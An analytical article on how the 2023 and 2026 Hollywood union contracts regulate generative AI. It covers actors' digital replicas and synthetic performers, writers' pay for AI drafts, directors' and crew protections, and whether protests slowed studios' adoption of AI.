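# Why protests failed to slow Hollywood's adoption of AI by 2026

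## The 2023 strikes and the claim that protests failed

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or sound from patterns learned in training data. It became a labor issue in Hollywood in 2023, when film and television writers, and then actors, went on strike partly over how studios might use it. Both strikes ended in contracts with rules on AI, and in 2026 the unions signed new contracts without striking. Studios kept finding uses for the technology. Stenlund (2026) wrote in *Hollywood har gått in i AI-eran*, an August article for the Swedish business site Dagens PS, that the protests were having no effect on the film industry. Whether that is right depends on what the protesters were asking for and what studios would have done if nobody had protested.

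### Who bargains with whom

Hollywood's studios compete for audiences but bargain with their workers as a bloc, through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The alliance took its present form in 1982 and negotiates for 300 production entities, according to AMPTP's *Members, History, and Mission*. Its members include old studios such as Paramount and Universal and newer arrivals such as Netflix, Apple and Amazon. According to LAist's explainer *AMPTP*, there are 58 separate labor agreements.

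Four unions matter most for AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers. SAG-AFTRA, with about 160,000 members, represents screen actors and other performers. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors and their teams, and IATSE represents most crew trades, such as camera, editing, costume and set work.

Each union has an industry-wide contract with the AMPTP that sets minimum pay and working conditions for a fixed term, usually three years. A strike threat is most effective in the weeks before a contract expires. Between expiries the terms mostly stay the same, so the AI rules that actors ratified in December 2023 had to last until June 30, 2026, however much the software improved. The next wait will be longer because both the writers and the actors agreed in 2026 to four-year contracts, as Dalton (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year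 contract with studios and streamers*. The DGA (2026) announced that the directors also ratified a four-year contract in June. IATSE negotiates next in 2027, according to Hannan (2026) in *AI & the Film Industry*.

### What the unions asked for in 2023

The writers went on strike on May 2, 2023, after WGA leaders rejected what the union called the AMPTP's final offer (WGA, 2023). Their strike lasted 148 days, until September 27, according to WGA's *2023 MBA Tentative Agreement* (2023). The actors' strike lasted 118 days, from July 14 to November 9. Writers and actors had not been on strike together for more than 60 years, according to the summer 2023 issue of SAG-AFTRA's magazine. They last did so in 1960, in a dispute that was also about a newer medium, when actors wanted payment for films shown on television.

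AI was a small part of the writers' written proposals. On May 1 the WGA (2023) published a list of them with the AMPTP's answers. Most of the list concerns pay, the size of writing staffs and residuals, which are payments for the reuse of a finished work. The union valued its proposals at about $429 million a year and the companies' offer at about $86 million. In a few lines on AI, the union proposed that AI could not write or rewrite scripts on projects under the WGA contract, and that companies could not train AI on the writers' work. AI also could not serve as source material, which is existing work that a writer adapts, often for less money and credit than an original script brings.

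The companies rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. Three days later the AMPTP (2023) gave its reasons. It said that writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how credits are decided, and that this was complicated because AI material cannot be copyrighted, so the subject needed much more discussion. It added that the existing contract already allowed only a person to count as a writer. By late August the companies had made a new offer, which included a promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*. The union rejected that offer too.

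The actors worried instead that a studio that owned footage of a performer might soon be able to make new performances from it. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) set out the union's demand for informed consent and fair pay whenever a company makes a digital replica of a performer (a computer-made copy of their voice or likeness) or uses AI to change a performance substantially.

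The two sides gave conflicting accounts of what the companies had offered in reply. At the press conference announcing the strike, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever without consent. In its written account four days later, the union said half a day. AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), dated July 13, called the claim false. It said the proposal allowed a company to use a background actor's replica only in the film the actor had been hired for, and required consent and a minimum payment for any other use. In another statement during the strike, the AMPTP said it agreed with the union that generating a new performance from someone's likeness requires consent and compensation. At least in public, then, both sides accepted that principle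 and were disputing its terms.

Both unions sought limits on generative AI rather than a complete ban. The writers wanted to prohibit its use for scripts and the use of scripts to train it, while the actors wanted conditions on its use. A studio could have accepted both demands in full and still used AI to plan shots, build backgrounds or cut a trailer.

### Where AI enters a production

A film begins in development, when writers produce a script and producers look for money. Pre-production follows, with casting, budgeting and planning, and then the shoot. Post-production includes editing, visual effects and sound, and distribution brings the film to an audience. The British Film Institute concluded in a report that generative AI can be useful at every one of these stages, according to Goldsmiths' *AI threats ‘significant’ to UK screen sector, report warns*.

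Before the shoot, AI can draft script material, draw storyboards and produce previsualization, the rough images or video that a crew uses to plan its shots. Industry leaders told the consultancy McKinsey that AI use was more developed in this phase than in others, partly because the work is technically simpler and less risky. A bad storyboard frame does little harm because audiences never see it. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* quotes a former streaming executive who saw people bringing clearer visual plans to pitches.

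The output of AI tools used after the shoot appears on screen. *CinemaWorld* (2026), a computer science survey of such tools, lists software that replaces faces, matches an actor's lips to dubbed dialogue and puts computer-generated characters into ordinary footage. In distribution, studios use AI to cut old series into short vertical clips for phones.

AI use in post-production can also change how crews shoot. *Hybrid Cinematography* (2026) studied generative reshooting, in which a model alters a shot after the crew has filmed it. The filmmakers in the study could see in advance where the model was likely to invent detail, so they worried less about getting one perfect take and more about capturing enough material for the model to work from. Some small productions rely on AI much more. One participant in the study behind *PrevizWhiz* (2026), a previsualization tool, worked on short dramas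 and said his first choice was to generate everything with AI. Live shooting was his last resort, for scenes that simpler methods could not handle.

So "using AI" can mean anything from one effects shot to a whole production. It also matters whether the software stands in for a person, and for whom:

- **An AI tool** does a piece of production work without standing in for a performer. For *Young Washington*, a 2026 film, the director Jon Erwin used AI to lay a raging torrent over a 50-foot trench, which spared his actors a dangerous stunt.
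- **A digital replica** copies a real performer. A typical case, described in SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), is an actor whom the producer scans for a particular film. The producer owns the scan but needs the actor's consent to use it.
- **A synthetic** is an AI-generated performer in a human role who is not recognizable as, or voiced by, any real person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" that the production company Particle6 introduced in 2025.

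A replica and a synthetic may look equally convincing on screen, and Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap in *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that their capabilities differ very little. The actors' 2026 contract treats them so differently because only a replica has a real person behind it, a union member with a right to consent and pay. For the same reason, a rising count of AI projects is little evidence of what the strikes achieved, because a studio could use AI tools on every title without replacing an actor or breaking a promise about replicas.

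### What The Economist and Dagens PS said

On August 4, 2026, The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era* described AI as "quietly playing a growing role" in every part of filmmaking, from script development to editing. Its evidence includes Netflix's statement that it had used AI on about 300 titles so far that year, and investments by Netflix and Google. Much of the rest comes from interviews, several with people who make or sell AI products. The article contains no survey of productions and no figures that track use over time.

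The article also does not say that protests failed. It reports that the director of an animated series gave it up after death threats, two days after Amazon MGM had approved it. It finds little evidence that AI is about to replace human stars. An executive at a leading talent agency says many actors have softened towards AI, but on condition of consent, control and compensation, which is close to what SAG-AFTRA struck for. The article predicts "plenty of hold-outs" and compares them to the filmmakers who once looked down on digital cameras. It says digital is now the norm for all but purists such as Christopher Nolan, who is president of the DGA.

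The Dagens PS article appeared the same day and draws much of its material from The Economist. It opens with its own verdict: "Protesterna biter inte på filmbranschen" (the protests are having no effect on the film industry), and AI has become a common tool in Hollywood. Further down, Stenlund writes more cautiously that the technology has so far mainly supported production and has not replaced creative workers. If that is so, it fits badly with the headline claim, because the strikers feared replacement most.

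Semafor had used similar framing a day earlier. It summarized a Los Angeles Times report that more than a tenth of Hollywood job advertisements were AI-related, and took this as a sign that the industry was adopting the technology despite public protests.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that protests failed could mean that they did not stop studios from adopting AI, did not slow its adoption, or did not change how studios use it. Each meaning requires different evidence.

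The protests did not stop Hollywood studios from using AI. In 2025, Netflix used an AI-generated building collapse in the Argentine series *The Eternaut*. But this is a failure only to people who want the technology gone, such as the director Kane Parsons, who has said he would make AI disappear if he could. The unions had not asked for that, and by 2026 TheWrap considered an outright ban impossible for any union to negotiate.

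Most readers probably take "protests failed" to mean that protests did not slow Hollywood's adoption of AI. Growth in use cannot establish this, because it doesn't show how much AI Hollywood would have used without the protests. Suppose a streaming company uses AI on 300 titles in a year. If it would have used AI on 400 without the protests, they slowed its adoption considerably, but if it would have used AI on 300 anyway, they had no effect.

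There is no Hollywood without the 2023 strikes to compare with the real one, and the substitutes are imperfect. One is producers beyond the reach of the American unions, such as the Chinese makers of "micro-dramas", very short serials for phones, who increasingly use AI. But micro-dramas are cheap and quick to make, so their producers might well have adopted AI sooner anyway. Comparing Hollywood before and after 2023 is worse, because video models improved so much that the comparison would mostly measure their improvement. A better test might compare crafts with strict AI rules to crafts with loose ones inside the same studios. Individual canceled projects can also help if there is a record of why they were canceled.

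A successful strike could speed up AI adoption rather than slow it, because more expensive labor gives studios more reason to look for substitutes. SAG-AFTRA (2023) projected that its strike contract would bring performers and their benefit plans just over $1 billion in new money.

Secrecy also makes studios' use of AI harder to measure. An industry executive told the Los Angeles Times that studios "never talk about it in public". Semafor linked this silence to the strikes and to skeptical consumers. If studios hide their use of AI for fear of criticism, protests could lower recorded use without changing actual use.

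Whether protests changed *how* studios use AI is easier to answer. The evidence would be contract texts and signs that productions obey them, such as consent forms, payments, notices to the union and arbitrators' rulings. The companies' offers from before each strike are also on record, and they give a rough idea of what would have happened without protest. On May 1, 2023, the writers could have had annual meetings, and 148 days later they had binding rules. That difference is a reasonable first estimate of what the strike won on AI, though the companies might have conceded something later without a strike. For the actors, the estimate depends on whose account of the AMPTP's July 13 proposal is accurate. If the AMPTP's is, the companies had offered before the strike began to get background actors' consent and pay them for any reuse of their scans, and the strike won only what the final contract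 added to that offer.

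## What the actors' contracts allow and forbid

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), the contract that ended the actors' strike, devotes about 17 pages to AI. Those pages begin with an acknowledgment that producers have long used digital technology to copy and alter performers and may continue to do so. The rest covers when a producer must ask an actor, what it must pay and when it must bargain with the union. Some members had picketed for a ban. In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the union gave practical reasons for not seeking one: federal labor law limits what it can bargain over, and it has no control over companies it has no bargaining relationship with.

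The 2026 contract keeps this framework but changes many of the details. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the AI changes and gives the earlier rule for four of them. Because it is a summary, an arbitrator reading the full contract might interpret some of the limits slightly differently.

### Replicas made on the job

When a producer makes a digital replica of an actor it has hired, the contract calls the result an employment-based digital replica. In 2023, producers usually made these by scanning the actor. The producer must give 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at hiring if it hires the actor less than 48 hours before the scan. It also needs the actor's consent in a separately signed or initialed passage. Time spent on the scan counts as work. If the actor has no other paid work that day, the producer owes a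 day's pay, or half a day's for a four-hour session scheduled to suit the actor.

An actor may refuse a scan, but the producer may then hire someone else. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged this to its members in 2023. It said producers had already been making scans a condition of employment, but less openly, and that actors would now at least know before they took the job. Since 2026 a producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan. The producer does not have to volunteer the reason, so the rule mostly helps actors who know to ask for it.

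Using the replica also requires consent, which must include a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica will do. The actor's pay depends on how much work the replica replaces. Suppose a producer hires an actor for one day and has her replica perform scenes that would have taken her four more. The producer owes her four more days' pay at her own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, and residuals if she would have earned them in person. The producer estimates the number of days, but must do so in good faith and by objective criteria. A replica therefore saves the producer little on the actor's pay, although it may save on crew, sets and travel.

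The producer owes nothing more, however, if the actor's existing deal would have covered the extra days, or if the replica only changes a scene the actor performed, for instance by moving a passenger from the front seat of a car to the back. Actors on the contract's Schedule F also get no additional pay. Schedule F covers performers who make more than $80,000 for a film, according to Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Contract Falls Short on AI*. The rules on use don't cover stunts that would seriously endanger a person or scenes in which nobody could recognize the actor, such as when the character is masked.

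To use the replica in a different film, the producer must get new consent and negotiate a new fee of at least the day performer's minimum. The producer cannot get that consent when first hiring the actor unless the films are planned as a set, such as a trilogy, and the producer describes how the replica will be used in each one.

The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica covered only replicas made with the performer's "physical participation". It left out those that a producer can now make from the footage it shot for the film, without a scan. The 2026 contract counts these replicas as employment-based, so the same protections apply.

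### Replicas made elsewhere

A producer may also want the likeness of an actor who is not working on the film, which the contract calls an independently created digital replica. One example is a replica that an actor already owns and licenses out. Under the 2023 contract, the producer had to get consent, negotiate a price and pay into the union's benefit plans, but there was no minimum price, so an actor with little bargaining power might have accepted very little. The 2026 contract makes the day performer's rate the minimum and adds residuals. The 2023 consent rule does not cover satire, commentary, docudrama and other uses that the First Amendment protects, so neither consent nor payment was ever automatically required for them.

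Consent continues after an actor's death unless the actor limited it. If the actor never consented, the producer must ask whoever holds the rights, or the union if the producer cannot find that person. SAG-AFTRA argued in 2023 that these rules went further than state law, because even California, which protects a person's likeness after death, offers limited protection against its use in films.

State law repeats part of the consent rule for living performers. California's Assembly Bill 2602, in force since 2025, applies to contract terms that let a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. The law is therefore most useful to performers outside the union contract. According to SAG-AFTRA, New York's governor has signed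 a law against deceptive synthetics, but the union presented it as protection for consumers.

### Changes to a recorded performance

A producer needs the actor's consent to alter a recorded performance digitally, unless the result remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Previously, a producer could rewrite the script after the shoot, alter the scene to match and claim that the result was still "as scripted". Since 2026, the only script that counts is one the actor received by the last day they performed the scene.

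Producers don't need an actor's consent for ordinary finishing work. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains these exceptions as room to "fix it in post". They include make-up, noise, timing, pitch, visual effects and "an adjustment in dialogue". Producers may also change dialogue to sell a film in a particular market, for example by removing talk of a plane crash from the airline version.

The 2023 contract put dubbing on the same list. A studio could use AI to make an actor speak Spanish in their own voice, with matching lips, without asking the actor. The 2026 contract reverses this, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. Productions that start shooting earlier stay under the old rule, no matter when the studio dubs them.

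Animation contracts addressed dubbing early. The television animation contract that members ratified in 2024 made voice actors eligible for residuals when a company digitally alters their performance into a foreign language, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025). It also specified that "voice actors" includes only humans, and it protected replicas that do not sound like the actor's natural voice, which matters to people who play cartoon characters. The 2026 animation contract keeps the terms written for animation and adds the AI gains from the live-action deal, according to Lang's *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (2026). Members ratified it in October, along with a similar contract for basic cable, and both run until June 30, 2030, according to Ray's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026).

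### Strikes, sales and training

Studios could weaken a strike by using replicas to keep working. In July 2024 SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer would need consent to use a replica during a strike, and that actors could withhold it. But if an actor had consented before the strike, the producer could go ahead with that use. The 2026 contract bars studios from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. This seems to close the gap, because the ban depends on whether the use requires consent, not on whether the actor has already given it. Studios can still make changes that never needed consent.

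The 2024 bulletin also acknowledged that the contract had no rules on storing replicas. Producers may now give access only to people with a legitimate business need and must make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent copying. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the contract's protections in writing. Other new clauses forbid nude or sexual scenes with a minor's replica and restrict how producers may use fingerprints, palmprints and iris scans.

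The protections against AI training are much weaker. In 2023 the companies agreed to regular meetings about payment, "if any", for the use of recorded performances to train AI that makes synthetics. SAG-AFTRA told members at the time that none of the Hollywood guilds had won a right of consent over training, and the actors still lack one. Since 2026 a producer that licenses performances for training must notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the license, but the union cannot stop the deal.

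Even that duty applies only if the producer receives payment, the licensee is an unaffiliated company, and the AI system is public-facing and commercially available. A studio that trained a private model on its own library would owe the union no notice under this clause.

The 2023 contract also requires each company to meet with the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how the company uses and plans to use generative AI. Confidentiality agreements cover these meetings, so the union may know much more about AI in the studios than it can publish.

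### The rule on synthetics

A synthetic copies no real person who could give or refuse consent, so the 2023 contract involved the union instead. If a producer wanted to use a synthetic in a human role that a union performer would otherwise have filled, it had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any", but the two sides did not have to reach an agreement. SAG-AFTRA pointed out that "consideration" is a legal term that can cover more than money. According to Truthdig, the actor and director Satu Runa thought the union should have opposed synthetics outright.

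One provision does require consent when a producer names a real actor in a prompt to get that actor's eyes, nose, mouth or ears, and the feature is recognizable in the result. The producer must also negotiate with the actor, so a prompt that combined three actors' features would require three negotiations.

In the 2026 contract, companies accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that human performers will continue to do the work the contract covers. The contract also adds a test for producers, who state that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or series. This is weaker than a promise never to do so, but the union can take a breach to arbitration.

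A producer would first have to decide whether its character is a synthetic. The rule doesn't cover monsters and other non-human characters. It also doesn't cover a generated human with a real actor's voice, although the producer must hire that actor under the union contract. The voice exception could become an important way around the rule, since it lets a producer generate a character's whole body and pay only for the voice.

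If the character is a synthetic, the producer notifies the union and the two sides bargain on a fixed schedule. The producer has to show significant additional value over both a human actor and a digital replica of one. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetics by citing scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. The comparison with a replica makes the test considerably harder, because a replica can do those scenes too. He also mentioned a character who is synthetic in the story, for which the producer's case looks stronger.

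If they cannot agree, the union may go to arbitration and seek damages that "will not necessarily be limited" to what a human actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month.

Nobody has defined "significant additional value", and the union treats this as an advantage. Crabtree-Ireland argues that companies face as much uncertainty as actors do, and that it deters them because an arbitrator may disagree with their view of a synthetic's value. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the process lets both sides work out the rules on real projects and helps them prepare firmer language for the next contract.

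According to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*, critics inside the union think the standard is too vague to hold and expect studios to test it. They also object that the union cannot strike over AI until 2030. A producer can choose which synthetic performer to defend first, and would probably pick a case it expects to win. If an arbitrator then interpreted the standard loosely, that would settle much of the uncertainty, and the union, unable to strike, would have to wait for the next contract to tighten the wording.

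### When a synthetic would pay

The union's argument can be put as a simple calculation. A producer that wants a synthetic in order to save money comes out ahead only if

saving > cost of delay + (chance of losing the arbitration × damages).

For one type of guest engagement in a single episode of a half-hour series, the 2026 contract sets a minimum of $12,889, or about $13,000. If making a synthetic performer for the role costs $3,000, the production saves $10,000, before the $2,000 that the delay costs it. The $3,000 and $2,000 figures are invented for illustration.

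| Illustrative case | Chance of losing | Damages | Delay plus expected damages | Result for the producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages equal the actor's pay | 50% | $13,000 | $8,500 | Gains $1,500 |
| Damages are three times the pay | 50% | $39,000 | $21,500 | Loses $11,500 |
| Three times the pay, but a lenient arbitrator | 10% | $39,000 | $5,900 | Gains $4,100 |

The clause on damages matters because, if damages could never exceed the actor's pay, the producer would come out ahead even with a 50% chance of losing. At the same odds, any award above $16,000 would make the synthetic a bad bet. The last row shows the outcome critics fear, in which arbitrators accept most claims of added value and large damages hardly matter because producers rarely pay them.

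The damages needed to deter a producer also rise with the amount a synthetic performer would save. If a synthetic would save $1 million and the producer has an even chance of losing in arbitration, damages would have to approach $2 million, and it is unclear whether an arbitrator would award that much. The threat of delay does little to deter a producer that gives notice a month early. A producer could also give no notice and hope the union never finds out, in which case the chance of detection matters as much as the chance of losing.

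On the other hand, a producer that only wants to save money may have a weak case, because it must show value to the film and not just to its budget. It could reply that the savings paid for something else on screen, which the undefined standard doesn't rule out as an argument.

No arbitration over a synthetic appears to have become public by late 2026, so there are no real figures for the odds or the damages. Before members ratified the contract, two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The new test cannot explain why the studios had held back until then. The 2023 bargaining duty might have contributed, but so might the quality of the software or a lack of interest.

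### Five uses under the contract

**Generated background.** If a producer films two actors in a bare room and uses AI to put a city behind them, the actors' contract requires nothing, because the scenery doesn't replace a performer and adding visual effects to a shot doesn't require consent. If the producer fills the street with generated people, the contract's rule on synthetic performers may apply.

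**Altered dialogue.** After the shoot, a producer might change an actor's line from "I'll call him" to "I killed him" and adjust the voice and lips to match. The producer should need the actor's consent to a specific description of the change, because the new line alters the performance and isn't in the script the actor received. The producer might claim the exception for "an adjustment in dialogue", but if the exception covered this change, little of the consent rule would remain. A producer that alters a background actor's face to give them a line must pay them as a day performer.

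If a producer scans 100 background actors to fill a stadium, each must get notice, give consent and be paid for the time the scan takes. The producer owes no further fee for using the replicas as a crowd in the same film. But the producer cannot use a replica to avoid hiring the person it copies, or to avoid hiring the number of human background actors that the contract covers. In one of the contract's two background schedules, the 2023 deal raised that number from 57 to 85 a day on films and from 22 to 25 on television.

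Reuse in another film requires at least a day's minimum pay and new consent, which the producer cannot collect at hiring. The AMPTP said it had offered similar terms before the strike. The rules do not apply to "tiling", the older technique of filming one group in several positions and joining the shots.

**Synthetic extra.** A generated passer-by who looks human and resembles nobody in particular counts as a synthetic. If a human would otherwise have played the part, the producer must notify the union, bargain and show significant additional value. Showing that value would be hard for an ordinary pedestrian. The rule is less clear for large crowds. The 2023 duty applied when a synthetic replaced someone the producer would have hired under the union contract, and a producer could argue that the 86th person in a film crowd falls outside it. The summary of the 2026 terms refers more broadly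 to human roles that a human would otherwise perform, which leaves less room for that argument.

**AI dubbing.** If a film starts shooting in July 2027 or later, a studio needs the lead actor's consent to use their replica to produce a Spanish version. Films that start shooting earlier don't require this consent. The new rule concerns replicas, so a studio may still not need consent if it hires a human to voice the Spanish dialogue and uses AI only to match the lead's lips.

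## What the writers', directors' and crew contracts allow and forbid

The actors' rules are based on an identifiable person's face or voice. A writer's work is harder to recognize in AI output, because a model trained on thousands of scripts may produce a scene that resembles none of them. The writers' contract works mostly through pay and credit, setting what a company owes a writer once a project uses AI text.

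### AI drafts and the writer's fee

In Article 72 of the contract that the WGA signed to end the writers' strike (WGA, 2023), the companies agree that generative AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer". They also agree that AI-generated text is not "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts it covers.

The writers' union first proposed a ban on AI-written scripts, but Article 72 of its contract allows them. The AI's text doesn't reduce the human writer's minimum pay or claim to credit. The law firm Akin writes in *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* that producers can give writers AI-written material and instruct them to use it.

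A company that gives a writer AI-generated text must tell the writer that AI produced it. The company cannot count the text as assigned material, which would lower the writer's fee, or as source material, which would weaken the writer's credit. It also cannot use the text to deny the writer "separated rights", the extra rights that the writer of an original story can keep, for instance over sequels or publication.

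The contract gives an example in which a company generates a screenplay with AI and hires Writer A to rewrite it. Without Article 72, the company might have offered A a rewrite fee. Instead, it owes A at least the minimum for a full screenplay written from scratch, including the additional payment meant for writers who start with no assigned material. If the company later hires Writer B to rewrite A's version, B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, because B is rewriting a person's work.

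The 2026 contract makes this rule a little more valuable. WGA (2026) won a separate minimum for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. The fee is $57,500 on a high-budget film and $31,500 on a low-budget one. It applies only to rewriting an "assigned screenplay", and an AI draft doesn't count as assigned material when the company works out the fee, so a writer hired to replace an AI draft should get the full screenplay minimum instead. Companies must also guarantee a paid rewrite to writers they hire for a first draft at 225% of the minimum or less, up from 200%. That guarantee probably also covers a writer who starts from an AI screenplay, since the union considers that person the first writer.

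The rules have two weak points. First, the contract sets only minimum pay, so a company could argue that the AI draft makes the job smaller and offer less to a writer who normally earns far more than the minimum. Second, the rules apply only to AI text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". A company could release an AI-written novel and then hire a screenwriter to adapt it, treating the novel as source material. The companies agreed not to publish AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision", but the union would have to prove that purpose, which could be difficult if the novel had sold some copies.

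### Who decides whether a writer uses AI

A company cannot require writers to write with a program such as ChatGPT as a condition of employment, but it can require other kinds of AI software, such as a plagiarism checker. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent and must follow its policies. The company may refuse, for example because AI text could make the script harder to copyright.

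If the writer and the company both agree to the writer's use of AI, the script counts as literary material and the writer keeps full pay and credit. A writer who uses AI to finish a script in half the time still earns the same amount, at least when the company pays a flat fee.

The right to refuse AI probably protects established writers more than new ones. A company can't require writers to use AI, but Article 72 doesn't stop it from preferring applicants who volunteer to use it, and a writer without other offers may well volunteer.

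### AI in development

Much of development happens before a company hires a writer, or without one. Executives read submissions, compare premises and decide which scripts to pursue. Article 72 doesn't restrict AI in any of this work. A studio can have a model summarize a thousand scripts, suggest 50 premises for a thriller, or predict which of them would sell.

The writers' contract protects the pay of writers whom a studio hires, but it doesn't oblige the studio to hire them. Suppose a studio used to pay three writers to each develop a version of an idea, then chose one. It could now generate three outlines with AI, choose one and hire a single writer. That writer would get everything the contract promises, and the other two would have no claim.

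The disclosure requirement also has limits. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, says a company must disclose whether any material it gives writers was generated by AI or incorporates AI text. The clause itself applies only when the company instructs the writer to use AI-produced material as the basis for a script. An executive who pastes a chatbot's criticisms into a page of notes might reasonably claim that the notes are not the basis for a script. The guild's reading would cover those notes, and an arbitrator might have to decide which reading is correct.

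The guild relies on older rules for some uses of AI. In its guide, it tells writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, arguing that a transcript counts as written material the company hasn't paid for. This objection to unpaid work would apply equally to a transcript by a human stenographer.

In television, staffing rules may protect more jobs than the AI article does. For many streaming and pay-television series shot in the United States or Canada, the company must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. Each position lasts 20 weeks or the length of production, whichever is shorter. The 2023 contract applied this rule when production began after the writers' room had closed. For rooms that open from January 2027, the new contract extends it to series where production and the writers' room overlap by up to three weeks. Studios must still employ these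 writers, whatever software the writers agree to use.

### Training on scripts

The writers sought a ban on AI training in 2023 but did not get it. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that that year's agreement leaves the question open and only reserves the right of the union and its members to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law. Some writers have kept rights to their scripts that the company did not buy, and they can argue that those rights cover AI training.

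The 2026 contract adds a notice-and-discussion clause, meaning that a company must tell the union and talk, but does not need its agreement. A company must give the WGA written notice if it grants a license that meets all of these conditions:

- The license covers literary material under the WGA contract.
- The licensee is a third party not affiliated with the company.
- The company receives compensation.
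- The purpose is to train a generative AI system that is public-facing and commercially available, so that it can create new outputs.

If the union asks, the company must then meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any", under a confidentiality agreement. The words "if any" mean that the contract doesn't guarantee payment, though a reader could infer a right to it from the guild's guide, which describes the notice as "including any remuneration for writers". The contract also sets no deadline for the notice, and the duty to give it arises when the company "grants" the license, so the union may first hear of a deal after the signing.

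The clause closely matches the one in the actors' 2026 contract and fails to cover the same cases, such as a private model trained on a studio's own library. If the union knew what to ask, it could still raise these cases at the twice-yearly meetings on AI that each company must hold on request. It could also use its right under federal labor law, which the contract preserves, to seek information it needs to enforce Article 72.

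In *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026), The A.V. Club called the guild's summary of the deal "fairly light" on AI and judged that licensing writers' work would become slightly more onerous. That seems right. Members still approved the contract with 90.4% of 4,738 votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026), though the contract covers much more than AI, including a large sum for the union's health plan.

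### Directors and their teams

The directors settled without a strike in 2023, and their AI terms are stronger than the writers' on one point. In a sideletter (a supplement to the main contract), the employers agree that duties customarily assigned to DGA members "must be assigned" to a person the contract covers, and that generative AI is not a person (DGA, 2023). This protects assistant directors and unit production managers as well as directors. A studio that used software to run the set in place of an assistant director would break the agreement, even if it offered compensation.

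Although the sideletter protects these duties, it doesn't protect the number of people who share them. If AI scheduling software lets one assistant director do the work of two, the studio can employ only one and still comply with this clause, because a person still has the job. The sideletter also includes nothing like the writers' right to refuse AI.

Under the DGA's contract, an employer that wants to use generative AI "in connection with creative elements" must consult the director or other employee concerned, but can go ahead even if that person objects. The guild's summary for members described twice-yearly meetings to "discuss and negotiate" over AI, but the sideletter requires the companies only to meet and discuss. Each company involved in developing or using AI for production must send at least one senior executive to these industry-wide meetings.

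Because the parties considered AI to be at an experimental stage, they set the sideletter to expire on June 30, 2026, unless they agreed to extend it. The directors therefore had to bargain again to keep its terms. They succeeded, and DGA (2026) listed the renewed safeguards among the highlights of its new contract, which runs until June 30, 2030. The guild said members ratified the contract "overwhelmingly" but gave no vote count.

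The main addition is that the director remains in that role whether a camera or a computer creates the images. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a guide for television directors, summarizes this rule as "footage is footage." Without it, a studio might have argued that a shot generated during post-production was not photography and that the director had no say in it. The companion guide on preparing for the shoot applies the principle to every creative element, whatever technology the production uses.

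The guild calls this "control" over AI-generated footage, but that seems too strong, since under the guides the employer's duty before using AI is still to consult the director. A director probably can't stop a studio from generating a flood scene with AI, for example, but can insist on directing it. A television director's control is also limited because producers usually have the final say on an episode.

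While negotiating a director's employment, studios must also disclose whether and how the project will use AI, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. This may be the most useful of the new terms for a director who objects to AI, because refusing a job is easier than quitting one, and a well-known director can make a promise about AI part of the deal.

The directors got much the same terms on AI training as the writers. The Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios* reports that studios must notify the DGA if they decide to license a director's work to train a system that creates new work. The AMPTP would not agree to share revenue from public-facing AI models. Insiders told TheWrap that the studios had not yet found a way to earn significant money from such licenses and did not want to bargain over hypothetical ones.

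The employers will also pay for a program to improve directors' AI skills. Together with the footage rule, this suggests that the DGA expects AI to spread and wants its members to direct it rather than keep it off film sets.

### Crews and animators

IATSE published its principles on AI in 2023. According to Hannan, the union accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as it doesn't cost them their jobs. These principles don't bind employers, but Hannan adds that members' use of AI counts as union work under their contract. If a studio has an editor clean up dialogue with AI, the editor still earns union pay and benefits for that time, and the studio can't reclassify the task as computer work outside the contract.

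IATSE's main studio contract dates from 2024 and expires on July 31, 2027. It allows AI on set and in post-production, but a studio cannot require an employee to write prompts in a way that displaces another employee covered by the contract. Displacement would be hard to prove. When a production hires two assistant editors instead of three, the reason may be AI, a smaller budget or a shorter schedule, and the person who would have been the third may never learn that the job was possible.

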